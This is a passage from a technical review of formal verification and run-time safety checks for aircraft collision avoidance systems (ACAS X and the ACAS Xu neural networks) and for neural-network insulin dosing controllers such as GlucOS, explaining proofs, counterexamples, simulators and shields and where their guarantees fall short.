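The table is also too large for many aircraft. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) puts the full output of the optimisation at hundreds of gigabytes. Engineers thinned out the horizontal table for ACAS Xu by a factor of about 180, but it still took up more than 2 gigabytes, while recent flight-management computers have 512 megabytes of memory. A set of 45 small neural networks, trained to approximate the table's scores, needed less than 3 megabytes. The networks also give an answer for every situation between the table's entries, and there are too many of these to check one by one.

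### Proving where an advisory is safe

Jeannin and colleagues analysed the airliner version of ACAS X. Their model is a hybrid system, which combines discrete events, such as a new advisory, with differential equations for continuous motion. The aircraft with ACAS X keeps a straight horizontal course, but its pilot can change its vertical speed. The other aircraft, called the intruder, flies straight at a constant speed.

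In the simplest case, the two aircraft fly head-on, the intruder stays level, and the pilot reacts at once to an advisory to climb at 1,500 feet a minute or more, which is 25 feet a second. Write *v* for the aircraft's present vertical speed, *u* for the advised speed and *a* for the least upward acceleration that the model expects of the pilot, a quarter of gravity or about 8 feet per second squared. The aircraft reaches the advised speed after (*u* − *v*)/*a* seconds. From then on, its height gain after *t* seconds is at least

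*ut* − (*u* − *v*)²/2*a*.

The first term is the height gained by climbing at full speed from the start, and the second is the height lost while getting up to that speed. A pilot who climbs harder than the advisory requires will be above this path, so the path is the worst case for an intruder below.

The danger begins when the horizontal distance falls to 500 feet. With a starting distance *r* and a closing speed *c*, this happens at *t* = (*r* − 500)/*c*. The aircraft is climbing, so it is lowest at the start of the dangerous period. If it has reached the advised speed by then, an intruder that starts at height *h* relative to it will pass safely below as long as

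*h* < *ut* − (*u* − *v*)²/2*a* − 100.

If both aircraft start level at the same height, *h* and *v* are zero and the lost height is 39 feet. The condition becomes 25*t* > 139, so the pilot needs about 5.6 seconds. At a closing speed of 900 feet a second, the aircraft must start at least 5,500 feet apart.

If the pilot takes three seconds to respond and, in the worst case, accelerates downwards at a third of gravity during the delay, the aircraft drops 48 feet and must then stop descending before it can climb. This raises the time needed from 5.6 seconds to 17, and the starting distance to almost 16,000 feet.

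The full proof covers climbing and descending advisories and allows the system to change its advice any number of times. Jeannin and colleagues proved in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for hybrid systems, that no near collision occurs in the model if the aircraft start in a safe region and every new advisory is also safe where the system issues it. They first defined the region as a condition on every future moment, which suits a proof but is slow to evaluate. They then derived a set of plain inequalities, including the one above, and proved the two versions equivalent. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) uses this pair to show how a proof about one version of a model can carry over to another.

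The safe region does not depend on the probabilities behind the table, but the figures for how quickly and strongly pilots respond come from the same research as the table's design, so the two models are not fully independent. If real pilots respond more slowly than these figures, the table may advise them too late, and the check may approve that advice.

### What the comparison found

The table stores scores for 648,591,384,375 states. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues compared the table's advice with the safe regions in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015). They counted a state as a counterexample if the table's advisory was outside its safe region and another advisory would have been safe. With a three-second delay for the pilot, they found 15.2 billion counterexamples, or 2.3% of the states.

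The remaining 97.7% includes states in which no advisory met the condition. The 2016 paper counts these separately, at 10 to 14 billion depending on the assumed delay and acceleration. It also says that this comparison covered only the 196 billion states with no previous advisory. About 15 billion of those (nearly 8%) were counterexamples. Neither percentage is a probability of collision, because the table stores dangerous situations more densely and the count does not weight states by how often they occur.

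In one counterexample, the intruder is 4,000 feet ahead and 600 feet higher, descending at 1,500 feet a minute. The aircraft with ACAS X is climbing at 1,980 feet a minute, and the distance between them closes at 200 feet a second. ACAS X advises the pilot not to climb. The table below gives heights in feet above the ACAS X aircraft's starting height, calculated from these values assuming the pilot levels off at a quarter of gravity.

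| Seconds | Horizontal distance | Intruder | Aircraft if it keeps climbing | Aircraft if it follows the advisory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,000 | 600 | 0 | 0 |
| 17.5 | 500 | 163 | 578 | 68 |
| 20 | 0 | 100 | 660 | 68 |
| 22.5 | 500 | 38 | 743 | 68 |

Without the advisory, the aircraft would pass through the intruder's height while the two were still far apart, and be more than 400 feet above it when they met. If the pilot levels off, the vertical gap is at most 95 feet throughout the dangerous period, so a near collision occurs unless ACAS X changes its advice in time. The ACAS X team had found the same behaviour in simulations and was already correcting it. The 2015 paper describes a similar case. Engineers traced it to inaccurate timing estimates in the table and improved that part of the system as a result.

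ACAS X often changes its advice, and its designers regarded many of the counterexamples as false alarms. Jeannin and colleagues therefore defined a weaker requirement, called *safeable*, which an advisory meets if it is safe or if a later advisory can still prevent a near collision. They tested this using the lowest and highest paths that the first advisory allows, followed by the strongest correction available. The number of counterexamples fell to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on the assumed delays and accelerations.

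In one of these, both aircraft are descending. The intruder starts 300 feet above the other aircraft and descends at 3,000 feet a minute, while the lower aircraft descends at 2,000. The table's advisory is for the lower aircraft to maintain its descent. But the strongest descent advisory ACAS X can issue is 2,500 feet a minute, so the intruder would keep gaining and no stronger descent advisory could prevent the near collision. An initial advisory to climb would have avoided it.

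The conditions are sufficient for safety but not necessary, so an advisory can fail them and still avoid a near collision. Jeannin and colleagues call the comparison a thorough test of the table rather than a verification. It covers only the states stored in the table, but aircraft are usually somewhere between them, and interpolation can then produce an advisory that is not the best choice at any of the neighbouring stored states. The comparison also assumes perfect sensors and omits the adjustments that ACAS X makes in flight for the ground or for other aircraft with the same system.

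The assumption that the intruder flies straight was a major restriction. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer later addressed it in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* by modelling the encounter as a game in which the intruder also makes decisions.

### Proving properties of the neural networks

ACAS Xu has 45 neural networks and chooses which to use based on the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft reach the same height. Each network takes five measurements, such as the intruder's distance and direction, and scores five options: a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or "clear of conflict", which requires no action.

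*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method for proving what such a network can output over a whole range of inputs. Each network has 300 units called ReLUs, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. If we fix which ReLUs are on, the rest of the network is linear and can be analyzed with the simplex method, a standard procedure for linear equations and inequalities. But 300 ReLUs have 2^300 on-off combinations, or about 10^90, which is too many to check one by one.

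A network with two ReLUs shows how splitting into cases works. One unit computes max(0, *x*), the other computes max(0, −*x*), and the output is their sum. Suppose *x* lies between −1 and 2, and someone wants to prove that the output never exceeds 2.5. The first unit can reach 2 and the second can reach 1, so adding their separate limits gives 3, which is too high to prove the claim. Splitting on the sign of *x* proves it. If *x* is at least 0, the second unit outputs zero and the sum is at most 2. If *x* is negative, the first unit outputs zero and the sum is at most 1.

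Sometimes no split is necessary. For example, if *x* is between 0.5 and 2, the second unit is always off. Reluplex uses such bounds to eliminate ReLUs, and tries to repair an inconsistent ReLU several times before splitting on it. In the ACAS Xu tests, splitting on about a tenth of the ReLUs often settled all the others.

Katz and colleagues tested ten properties. According to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), engineers who designed the collision avoidance software formulated the benchmark's original properties. Seven of the ten show the range of results, and each of the other three held for the one network it was tested on.

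| Situation | Required output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder | "Clear of conflict" scores better than a set threshold | Proved for 41 networks; no answer for 4 |
| Distant, much slower intruder | "Clear of conflict" is never the worst option | Violated by 35 networks |
| Intruder directly ahead (two properties) | Never "clear of conflict" | Proved for 42 networks |
| Intruder near and approaching from the left | Strong right turn | Proved for one network |
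| Large vertical separation | Never a strong turn | No answer |
| Large vertical separation after a weak left turn | "Clear of conflict" or weak left | Violated by one network |

The 35 violations turned out to be acceptable, because the networks favour repeating the previous advisory even when the intruder is far away. Here the specification was stricter than the engineers intended. The last violation was a real disagreement with the table. Simulations had also revealed it, and the developers planned to retrain the network. Checking the first property took 110 hours of computing in total. Katz and colleagues used rounded arithmetic for speed, so they could not fully guarantee the results.

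### From single outputs to whole flights

None of these properties guarantees that the aircraft will miss each other. For example, one requires that the network never output "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead. A controller that alternated between ordering left and right turns every second would always meet this requirement, but the aircraft would fly almost straight at the intruder. A proof that a flight is safe has to account for how the aircraft moves, how far it has turned and what the network outputs next.

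In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) analysed the complete loop of network and aircraft. They assumed the easiest possible conditions for the system, with perfect sensors, immediate turns and an intruder that flies in a straight line at constant speed.

The analysis searched backwards from near collisions. It divided all possible near-collision states into about 1.3 million groups and, for each possible turn, calculated where the aircraft could have been one second earlier. It then ran the networks on those earlier states to see which ones would have produced that turn. It repeated these steps until no earlier state remained, which meant the group was unreachable, or until the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system is inactive. A path from that distance to a near collision meant that the system had failed.

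Bak and Tran rounded positions, speeds and headings before passing them to the networks, to keep the number of cases finite. The resulting proof covers a system that includes the rounding step. The method uses only the networks' outputs, so it works for any type of network, but the number of rounded states has to stay manageable.

The search usually found a failure within a minute. Bak and Tran replayed such cases on the original networks, without rounding, and the aircraft still came too close. In one case, a slow aircraft began turning as soon as the intruder came within range but could not get out of the way in time. In another, the aircraft was already moving clear of a faster intruder behind it when the networks' advice turned it back into the intruder's path. In a third, the advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the near collision, just as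 the measured direction to the intruder jumped from −180 to 180 degrees, which are the same direction but very different inputs to the network.

Random simulation would have missed most such failures. In batches of 1.5 million encounters with both aircraft at the same height, Bak and Tran found an average of 17 near collisions per batch. When the aircraft were approaching each other's height, the average was 0.07, or about one in every 21 million encounters.

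Bak and Tran did prove in 32 minutes of computation that the rounded system is safe when the aircraft fly at 1,000 to 1,200 feet a second, but the proof covers their positions only at one-second intervals. Two aircraft closing at 2,400 feet a second cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone in less than half a second, so a near collision could happen between checks. They note that enlarging the sets of states would extend the method to continuous time.

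The result shows that networks can satisfy sensible requirements on single outputs and still direct an aircraft into a near collision under ideal conditions. It concerns an early prototype, not an operational system. The analysis covers the networks but not the table they approximate, so it doesn't show whether compression caused the failures.

### A run-time test derived from the proof

Both the safe regions and the closed-loop analysis assume a particular kind of flight. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) shows how to derive a run-time test of such assumptions from the model.

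Two measurements taken one second apart fit the model if some run of the model leads from the first to the second. At design time, the theorem prover turns this condition into an arithmetic test on the measured values by applying its rules to the model's choices and equations. It also proves that the model allows the transition between any pair of measurements that passes the test.

In the climb example, the pilot must gain at least 8 feet a second of vertical speed each second until the aircraft reaches 25. With *v* for the first reading and *v*′ for the next, one part of the test is

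*v*′ ≥ min(25, *v* + 8).

If the vertical speed rises from 8 to 17, the reading fits the model. If it rises only to 11, the pilot is responding too weakly and the proof no longer applies. The test also checks that the distance has fallen at the expected rate and that the intruder's vertical speed has not changed. If the test fails, the fallback could be a stronger climb advisory, but by then the aircraft has lost some of the height the proof relied on.

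ModelPlex can also derive a test to apply to the controller's choice before the command takes effect. For ACAS X, this test is the safe-region inequality. Jeannin and colleagues discussed with the ACAS X team three ways of using it. One was to add a shield that applies it to the final advisory. The other two were to use the safe regions to penalise unsafe advisories, either when the computer optimises the table or in flight. A shield gives the strongest guarantee while the model's assumptions hold, but it requires an extra component in the aircraft and a rule for the billions of states in which no advisory meets the condition.

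A correct test can still fail if a programmer implements it incorrectly. In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) used three theorem provers to extend the proofs from the model to the executable program, and tried the result on robots. The proofs left open whether the physical surroundings matched the model.

### Neural-controller verification in 2025 and 2026

The ACAS Xu networks are now a small problem by the field's standards. An annual competition compares verification tools on shared problems and hardware. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 25 sets of problems, still including ACAS Xu. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports eleven teams. Tools had 116 seconds for each ACAS Xu question,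 some of which originally took days.

The table gives the sizes of the networks in four of the 2026 problem sets. The tools did not necessarily answer every question about these networks.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | What the tool must decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for nine control tasks | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | Whether a system stays within its limits from every state in the certified set |
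| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | Whether single outputs meet the properties |
| CORA image classifiers | 575,000 and 1.1 million | 784 and 3,072 | Whether every image in a given set gets the right label |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | Whether small changes to the pixels of one image can change its label |

The questions about the largest networks are narrow, such as the effect of small changes to one photograph. The safety certificates, which work like the barrier function for the two water tanks, come closest to the question that Bak and Tran asked, because the tool must account for the system's motion and for every state within bounds. These problems involve at most 4,000 network parameters and six state variables. In another set, the tool must determine whether a neural controller keeps a simulated quadrotor stable, but a second small network approximates the physics, so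 a proof would still depend on how well that network matches a real quadrotor.

*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) argues that exact verification becomes intractable beyond a few thousand neurons, and notes that it requires full access to a network's weights. The size limit is too pessimistic for narrow questions. Verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, so some cases probably take exponential time, but Reluplex always needed far fewer than 300 nested splits on the ACAS Xu networks. For questions about a system's whole range of states, the competition's problem sizes suggest the limit is about right. The need for weights is a practical obstacle for anyone who buys an AI system from a company that keeps them secret.

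Verifiers can also be wrong. The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for an incorrect one. Ladner and colleagues tightened the rules for 2026 because, under the previous allowance for rounding errors, two contradictory answers could both count as correct if one tool proved a property and another found a counterexample just outside the permitted inputs.

A yes-or-no answer also leaves out how often a property fails. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) calculates upper and lower bounds on the probability that an ACAS Xu network violates a property when its inputs follow a given distribution. This would help engineers distinguish rare violations from common ones, but the bounds depend on that distribution, and a single violation does not necessarily lead to a collision.

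Christensen and colleagues return to the original memory problem with a design called a Safety Net. They train a network to imitate a collision avoidance table, run it on every entry, and store the correct advice for the entries it gets wrong in a small second table. In flight, the system checks the second table first and uses the network only if it finds nothing there. On two simplified, open-source systems related to ACAS X, the best networks got at least 97% of the entries right. The combined system took up almost a thousandth of the original space for horizontal advice and less than a tenth for vertical advice. The tables for the full ACAS X specifications are up to 10,000 times larger than the ones tested.

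The computer has checked every entry, so the match with the table is exact, and no proof about the network's internal workings is needed. This guarantee does not cover the points between entries, where an aircraft usually is, unless the system rounds its measurements to the nearest entry. A Safety Net also reproduces any bad advice in the table, including the kind that Jeannin and colleagues found.

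## Automated insulin delivery: bounding a learned controller with a model of the patient

The aircraft proofs relied on equations of motion that hold for every aircraft, but the same dose of insulin can have different effects in two people, or in one person at breakfast and at dinner. People with type 1 diabetes cannot make insulin, the hormone that helps the body's tissues take up glucose from the blood. Many wear a glucose sensor and an insulin pump, with software that sets a new pump rate every few minutes. A neural network is attractive for this job because it can learn to anticipate meals, but a badly wrong dose could be fatal. Researchers have therefore used models of the patient to limit what such a network may do.

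### Why insulin is hard to dose

The commonly accepted limits for blood glucose are 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL) (Kovatchev, *Diabetes Technology*, 2012). A person whose glucose falls well below 70 may lose consciousness, have a seizure or die. Long periods above 180 damage blood vessels. Venugopalan, Vijayanand and colleagues note in *GlucOS* (2024) that too much insulin can kill within hours and too little within days.

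Doctors aim for glucose to be between the two limits at least 70% of the time and below 70 mg/dL less than 4% of the time. A controller can meet the first target while the person spends seven hours a day outside the limits, so these targets are a much looser specification than "the tank never overflows".

Delays make even this target hard to reach. The sensor measures glucose in the fluid between cells, where the level lags behind that in the blood by 4 to 10 minutes in most studies. Injected insulin can take up to six hours to act fully, and nothing can remove it from the body. A controller that waits for glucose to rise after a meal will respond late, but one that doses in advance relies on a prediction. If that prediction leads to too much insulin, the pump can only stop delivering it, and the person has to eat sugar.

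### A patient in three equations

The Bergman minimal model, which dates from around 1980, divides the body into a few compartments and describes how glucose and insulin move through them. Singh, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Glycemic Safety Tube*, use a version with three quantities. *G* is the amount by which blood glucose exceeds its resting level *G<sub>b</sub>*, *I* is the amount by which insulin in the blood exceeds its resting level *I<sub>b</sub>*, and *X* measures how strongly insulin is acting on the tissues. With population-average values and time in minutes, the equations are:

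rate of change of *G* = −0.028*G* − *X*(*G* + *G<sub>b</sub>*) + *D*

rate of change of *X* = −0.025*X* + 0.000013*I*

rate of change of *I* = −0.093(*I* + *I<sub>b</sub>*) + *u*/12

Here *D* is the glucose arriving from meals and *u* is the pump rate. The pump changes the insulin in the blood, which changes the insulin action, which changes the glucose.

Suppose a person with a resting level of 80 mg/dL has a glucose level of 150, an insulin action of 0.01 and an empty stomach. The first term lowers glucose by 1.96 mg/dL a minute and the second by 1.5, for a total of about 3.5. If the person were three times as sensitive to insulin, the same amount of insulin in the blood would give an action of 0.03, and glucose would fall by about 6.5 a minute. A check that used the average values would badly underestimate this more sensitive person's risk of low glucose.

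The equations also show that insulin keeps acting after the pump slows down. If the pump has been running fast for some time and then returns to its background rate, 62% of the extra insulin action remains after half an hour and 30% after an hour. The real delay is longer, because the model puts insulin straight into the blood, whereas a real pump delivers it under the skin and it must then be absorbed.

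### Virtual patients in place of animals

The UVA/Padova simulator is a much larger model. It simulates how food moves through the stomach and gut, how insulin moves from the skin to the blood and liver, and errors in the sensor and pump. Its developers created 300 virtual patients (100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children) by drawing the model's parameters from distributions that describe people with type 1 diabetes. Simulating a day takes less than two seconds.

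In January 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted the simulator as a substitute for animal trials of automated insulin delivery. Three months later, the first human trials began in Virginia, Montpellier and Padova, using a control system developed entirely in simulation. *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development* (Balmus, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that six control algorithms have reached clinical practice since the FDA's decision. Simulation can also test cases that would be unethical or impractical to try on people. *Closed-loop insulin delivery for treatment of type 1 diabetes* lists sensor dropouts, large calibration errors and unannounced meals among them.

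The version that the FDA first accepted had important faults. It underestimated low glucose, according to *A statistical virtual patient population for the glucoregulatory system*, and in 2013 the developers changed how the model's insulin acts at low glucose levels and added glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose. The early versions also gave each virtual patient the same sensitivity to insulin all day, so the same meal produced the same glucose curve at any hour. The 2017 version added daily variation, which *In Silico Head-to-Head Comparison of Insulin Glargine 300 U/mL and Insulin Degludec* describes as extending the model's domain of validity from single meals to several. By that account, the simulator was not valid for an ordinary day of eating until nine years after the FDA accepted it.

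Older versions remain in use. *Towards the Integration of an Islet-Based Biosensor in Closed-Loop Therapies* uses a commercial version without daily variation and acknowledges that this limits what its multi-meal simulations can show. In *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026) list rigid modelling of exercise and limited handling of fat and protein as weaknesses of even the 2017 version.

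The FDA accepts the simulator as a substitute for animal trials of certain insulin treatments, but not for human trials. Kovatchev stresses that good performance in simulation does not guarantee good performance in people, and that simulation is mainly useful for testing extreme situations and ruling out poor designs. Many researchers also use a free Python version because, as *Shortcomings in the Evaluation of Blood Glucose Forecasting* explains, the original runs algorithms only in one commercial programming environment. Results from the free version depend on how faithfully its programmers reproduced the original.

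### How much evidence a model needs

Whether a model is good enough depends on its use. The engineering standard ASME V&V 40, published in 2018, built this idea into a procedure for assessing a model's credibility. The developer first states the context of use, meaning the exact role the model will play in a decision. The developer then assesses the model's risk by judging how much the decision depends on the model rather than on other evidence, and how much harm a wrong decision would do. Riskier uses require more thorough testing.

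A glucose model needs much stronger evidence behind it when it controls whether a pump releases a dose than when engineers use the same model to discard poor controllers before a supervised hospital trial. If the model misses a fault before the trial, the trial may still reveal it, and staff are present to treat low blood sugar. If the model misses a fault while the pump is treating a sleeping child at home, there may be no other safeguard.

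The FDA's 2023 guidance on computational models for medical devices extends the standard and defines eight categories of evidence, including checks of the code and comparisons with experiments. Balmus and colleagues consider population-based validation especially relevant to virtual trials. It compares predictions for a group with clinical data from a group, without matching individual patients. This suits a set of 300 virtual patients meant to cover the range of real ones. But a run-time check has to predict what a dose will do to one person in the next few hours, so the FDA's acceptance of the simulator is only weak evidence for a check that uses the same equations.

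A model's good fit can also be mistaken for validation when the same data were used to calibrate it, as with the 1996 blackout. Balmus and colleagues describe a 2023 study that used the simulator to assess faster-acting insulins. The simulated insulin concentrations matched measurements from 19 people, but the researchers had set the model's parameters using those measurements. ICH M15, an international drug-development guideline that regulators adopted in January 2026, encourages validation with independent data in all cases and says it may be essential for high-risk uses.

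### GlucOS: limiting insulin given in advance

GlucOS, which Venugopalan and colleagues built at the University of California, Davis, lets a neural network control an insulin pump without requiring anyone to trust the network. Its design is based on the observation that all correct dosing algorithms deliver the same total amount of insulin over a long enough period, because food and the body's own glucose production determine how much a person needs. Good algorithms differ in when they deliver it. GlucOS therefore lets the network set the timing but limits how far the network's total dose can differ from that of a simple, trusted controller.

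The simple controller uses only the sensor readings and the record of past doses to calculate how much insulin the person needs now and how much injected insulin has yet to act. It does not predict meals. Every five minutes, the network and the simple controller each propose a pump rate, and the gate adds up the differences between their proposals over the past three hours. If the total is within the limit, the pump uses the network's rate. Otherwise, the gate adjusts the rate to keep the total within the limit, which makes GlucOS a shield.

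The limit is three hours of background insulin. The body releases glucose even between meals, and people with type 1 diabetes need a steady supply of insulin to use it. For someone who needs 0.8 units an hour, the network may deliver up to 2.4 units ahead of the simple controller. If the network doses for a meal that never comes, the system can withhold insulin for the next three hours while the body's glucose production uses up the excess.

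Suppose a faulty network sets a rate of 8 units an hour, ten times the background rate, while the simple controller sets 0.8. The network's rate adds an extra 0.6 units every five minutes, so it uses up its allowance in 20 minutes. The gate then limits the pump to the simple controller's rate, which will probably fall because that controller accounts for insulin that has not yet acted.

The limit applies to insulin, not glucose, and 2.4 units can be enough to do harm. If one unit lowers this person's glucose by 50 mg/dL, 2.4 units with nothing to offset them could lower it by 120, from 150 to 30. The design relies on the insulin acting slowly enough for the body's glucose production to keep up. Venugopalan and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong prediction might still lead to low glucose.

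### What the GlucOS proofs cover

The simple controller is small enough to verify. In OpenAPS, an open-source system, the function that calculates doses has 1,192 lines of code, 63 inputs and settings, and 90 branches. The equivalent function in GlucOS has 25 lines, although the app that contains it, which people also have to trust, has about 5,100 lines.

The team rewrote the insulin delivery code in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in prover, and proved that key functions meet their stated conditions. They found nine bugs. The core algorithms were all correct, and the bugs were in parts that had seemed less critical, such as the user settings, but that affected the core algorithms in subtle ways. The phone runs Swift, so the team translated between the two languages by hand, line by line, with tests for each function. The proofs therefore apply to the Dafny code, which is a close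 copy of the Swift code that runs on the phone.

The proofs represent the person's true glucose level, which the app has no access to, with a variable that exists only for the prover. The team assumed that the difference between the true level and the sensor reading stays within the manufacturer's error bounds. None of the proofs shows that a person's glucose will stay between 70 and 180.

GlucOS also guards against errors between the gate and the pump. The pump's driver, which turns commands into signals, has 14,500 lines of code, and a bug in it could, for example, send a 3-unit dose twice. A small component compares every insulin command from the driver with the dose that the gate approved. The researchers attached a pump to a stuffed animal and altered the driver to add, drop and change commands, and the component detected every case.

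### Checking that the body responds as calculated

Even when the calculation is correct, the body may respond differently on a given day. During exercise, muscles can use glucose without insulin, and if the pump's tube hits a vein, the insulin acts much faster than usual. GlucOS therefore compares the measured change in glucose with the change it calculated, much as a ModelPlex monitor compares an aircraft's motion with a model of that motion.

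If the difference is below 30 mg/dL an hour, the system raises or lowers its target glucose by up to 10 mg/dL to compensate. If glucose is falling at least 30 mg/dL an hour faster than calculated, the system stops the insulin. If that lasts more than two hours, it alerts the person and switches to manual dosing.

Over 90 days of use by one person, the difference was at or above this threshold 9.0% of the time, or more than two hours a day on average. During that time, a proof that assumed the response matched the calculation would have had a false premise. The difference stayed at or above the threshold for at least half an hour in 49 episodes, but the longest was 65 minutes, so the system never switched to manual dosing. The researchers reviewed one week with the user and found that exercise had caused all five of that week's long episodes.

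Like other run-time monitors, the check detects problems late, and Venugopalan and colleagues warn that stopping the pump can be dangerous when glucose is high and little insulin is active. The network, the simple controller and the check also share one sensor, which the design assumes nobody has tampered with. If the sensor always read 60 mg/dL too high, the controllers would give too much insulin, and the check might miss the error because it uses only changes in glucose.

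### The GlucOS simulations and deployment

The researchers first tested the limit on 21 virtual patients from the free version of the simulator. The figures are the average share of time that glucose was between 70 and 180 mg/dL.

| Virtual patients | Simple controller | Network alone | Network with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88.3% | 93.5% | 92.9% |
| Adolescents | 82.0% | 85.2% | 82.4% |
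| Children | 77.3% | 86.6% | 85.4% |

The limit cost adults and children little, but it removed almost all of the network's advantage for adolescents.

The team then multiplied the network's doses by ten. Without the limit, the virtual patients spent all their time below 70, which would probably have killed real people. With the limit, they spent 78.22% of their time in range, compared with 88.44% under correct dosing. This is a large improvement, but the paper's average does not show how much of the other 21.78% was below 70, the main danger the limit is meant to reduce. The team's goal was to keep time below 70 under 4%.

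Seven people used GlucOS in daily life, but only one let it deliver insulin. That person used the simple controller for about two months before switching to the network. In the first full week with the network, time in range rose from 96.3% to 97.2%, and time below 70 fell from 0.67% to zero. The two controllers agreed 33.0% of the time, and the pump followed the network 39.9% of the time and the simple controller the remaining 27.1%. The gate therefore often overrode a network that nobody had tampered with. One week in one person is too little to show that the network was better, and the trial did not test the limit against a dangerous network.

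The other six were students who used only the app's alerts, for two months. The app fits a straight line to the last 20 minutes of readings and warns the user if the line reaches a low level within the next 15 minutes. Time below 70 fell for all six students, from an average of 2.7% to 1.6%. The study had no comparison group, so some of the change may have come from taking part.

### Learned controllers and new patients

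A controller that is safe for one patient may not be safe for another. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) examined this problem using eight algorithms that learn from rewards while trying to keep the total penalty for unsafe behaviour within a limit. The learned controllers recommended insulin doses and meals to simulated patients, who did not always follow the advice. For each diabetes type and age group, the researchers trained a controller on one virtual patient, then tested it on nine others without retraining, over seven simulated days instead of one.

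With seven of the algorithms, the training patients spent 83% to 89% of their time in range, above the 80% that the researchers had required, but the new patients spent only 74% to 78%. A risk score that penalises low glucose more heavily than high glucose was below its limit of 5 in training and above it for the new patients. With the eighth algorithm, both groups spent less than 40% of their time in range. Training on a single patient is a severe test, and training on many might produce a smaller drop. The result still shows that meeting a limit in training is poor evidence that an algorithm will meet it for a patient whose body works differently.

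Kwon and colleagues then added a shield. For each of the insulin doses that the controller rates most highly, it predicts the glucose level that would follow with each possible meal. The predictor is itself a neural network, which learned several typical patterns of glucose change from simulated data. For each new patient, it finds the mixture of these patterns that best fits the patient's recent readings. On data from the same simulator, its predictions over two hours were off by 2.82 mg/dL on average.

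The shield makes the controller less likely to choose an action if the predicted glucose falls below 80 or rises above an upper threshold somewhat under 180. If glucose is already below 60, the shield blocks all insulin and recommends carbohydrates, regardless of the prediction. The table gives time in range for new patients, without and with the shield, for two of the stronger algorithms.

| Patients | CPO | PPO-Lag |
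|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 80.8% → 85.5% | 77.5% → 85.6% |
| Type 2 with a pump | 81.5% → 95.1% | 78.8% → 93.0% |
| Type 2 without a pump | 74.9% → 80.0% | 77.3% → 81.8% |

The gains of 13 to 14 percentage points that the paper highlights come from pump users with type 2 diabetes, whose bodies still make some insulin. For type 1, the paper reports an average gain of 6.08 points, but its results for all eight algorithms average 4.5. The higher figure is close to the average for the six that improved. For type 2 patients without a pump, the shield increased time in range with every algorithm but made glucose fluctuate more with three.

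The researchers also tried a shield with fixed rules, but this crude fallback often did worse than no shield. It gave large insulin doses to correct high glucose, which caused lows. It then recommended meals to correct the lows, which sent glucose back up.

### Why the learned shield carries no proof

Kwon and colleagues prove a theorem about a shield that permits only actions with a predicted minimum glucose of at least 80 mg/dL. If, for any action, the predictor overestimates glucose by more than 10 mg/dL in at most 1% of cases, the true level will stay at or above 70 mg/dL with a probability of at least 99%. The reasoning is sound, but the shield they tested does not meet the theorem's conditions.

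The theorem requires a limit on how often the predictor makes large errors, and that limit must hold for every patient and every action. The experiments measured the predictor's average error on simulated data, which does not establish such a limit. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that unannounced meals or acute stress may invalidate the forecasts.

The shield also does not rule out risky actions, because it only subtracts a finite penalty from their scores. Suppose the controller gives a dangerous dose a probability of 99% and a safe dose 1%, and the penalty divides the odds of the dangerous dose by 150. The controller would still choose the dangerous dose about 40% of the time.

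The shield does not run its predictive check when glucose is between 60 and 80 mg/dL, because small errors in that range made it overreact. A person at 75 mg/dL is therefore close to the lower limit, but the shield leaves the controller's dose unchanged. The two-hour prediction horizon leaves another gap, because insulin can act for up to six hours and a dose that passes the check may still cause low glucose later.

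A design that rejects unsafe actions outright avoids some of these problems. In *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), the limiter rejects any action predicted to take glucose below 54 mg/dL. If no action remains, a separate safety controller takes over. Simulated adults spent 72.51% of their time in range, 2.54 percentage points more than with the baseline. But 54 mg/dL is the threshold for severe hypoglycaemia, so the limiter leaves no margin for prediction error. Its predictor is also a learned network without a proven error bound.

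### A guarantee for the three-equation patient

Singh and colleagues prove a simple controller safe instead of using a learned one. Their Glycemic Safety Tube works backwards through the three equations. It calculates a target insulin action from the glucose level, then the blood insulin needed to produce that action, then the pump rate needed to supply that insulin. With glucose limits of 70 and 180 mg/dL, it sets the target to no extra insulin action at or below 125 mg/dL, and to the maximum as glucose approaches 180.

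The theorem guarantees that glucose never leaves the range and that the pump never exceeds its maximum rate. This holds if the patient's parameters, the glucose from meals and the errors in estimating the patient's state all stay within known bounds, the system starts inside its limits, and six inequalities are satisfied. The proof requires that at 180, the top of the range, insulin is acting strongly enough to make glucose fall despite the largest allowed meal, and that at 70, the bottom, glucose is rising.

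The condition at 70 is hard to meet because a pump cannot remove insulin. With a resting level of 80, the body raises glucose by only 0.28 mg/dL a minute (0.028 × 10). Leftover insulin action lowers it by 70*X*, so *X* has to be below 0.004, whereas *X* was 0.01 in the earlier example.

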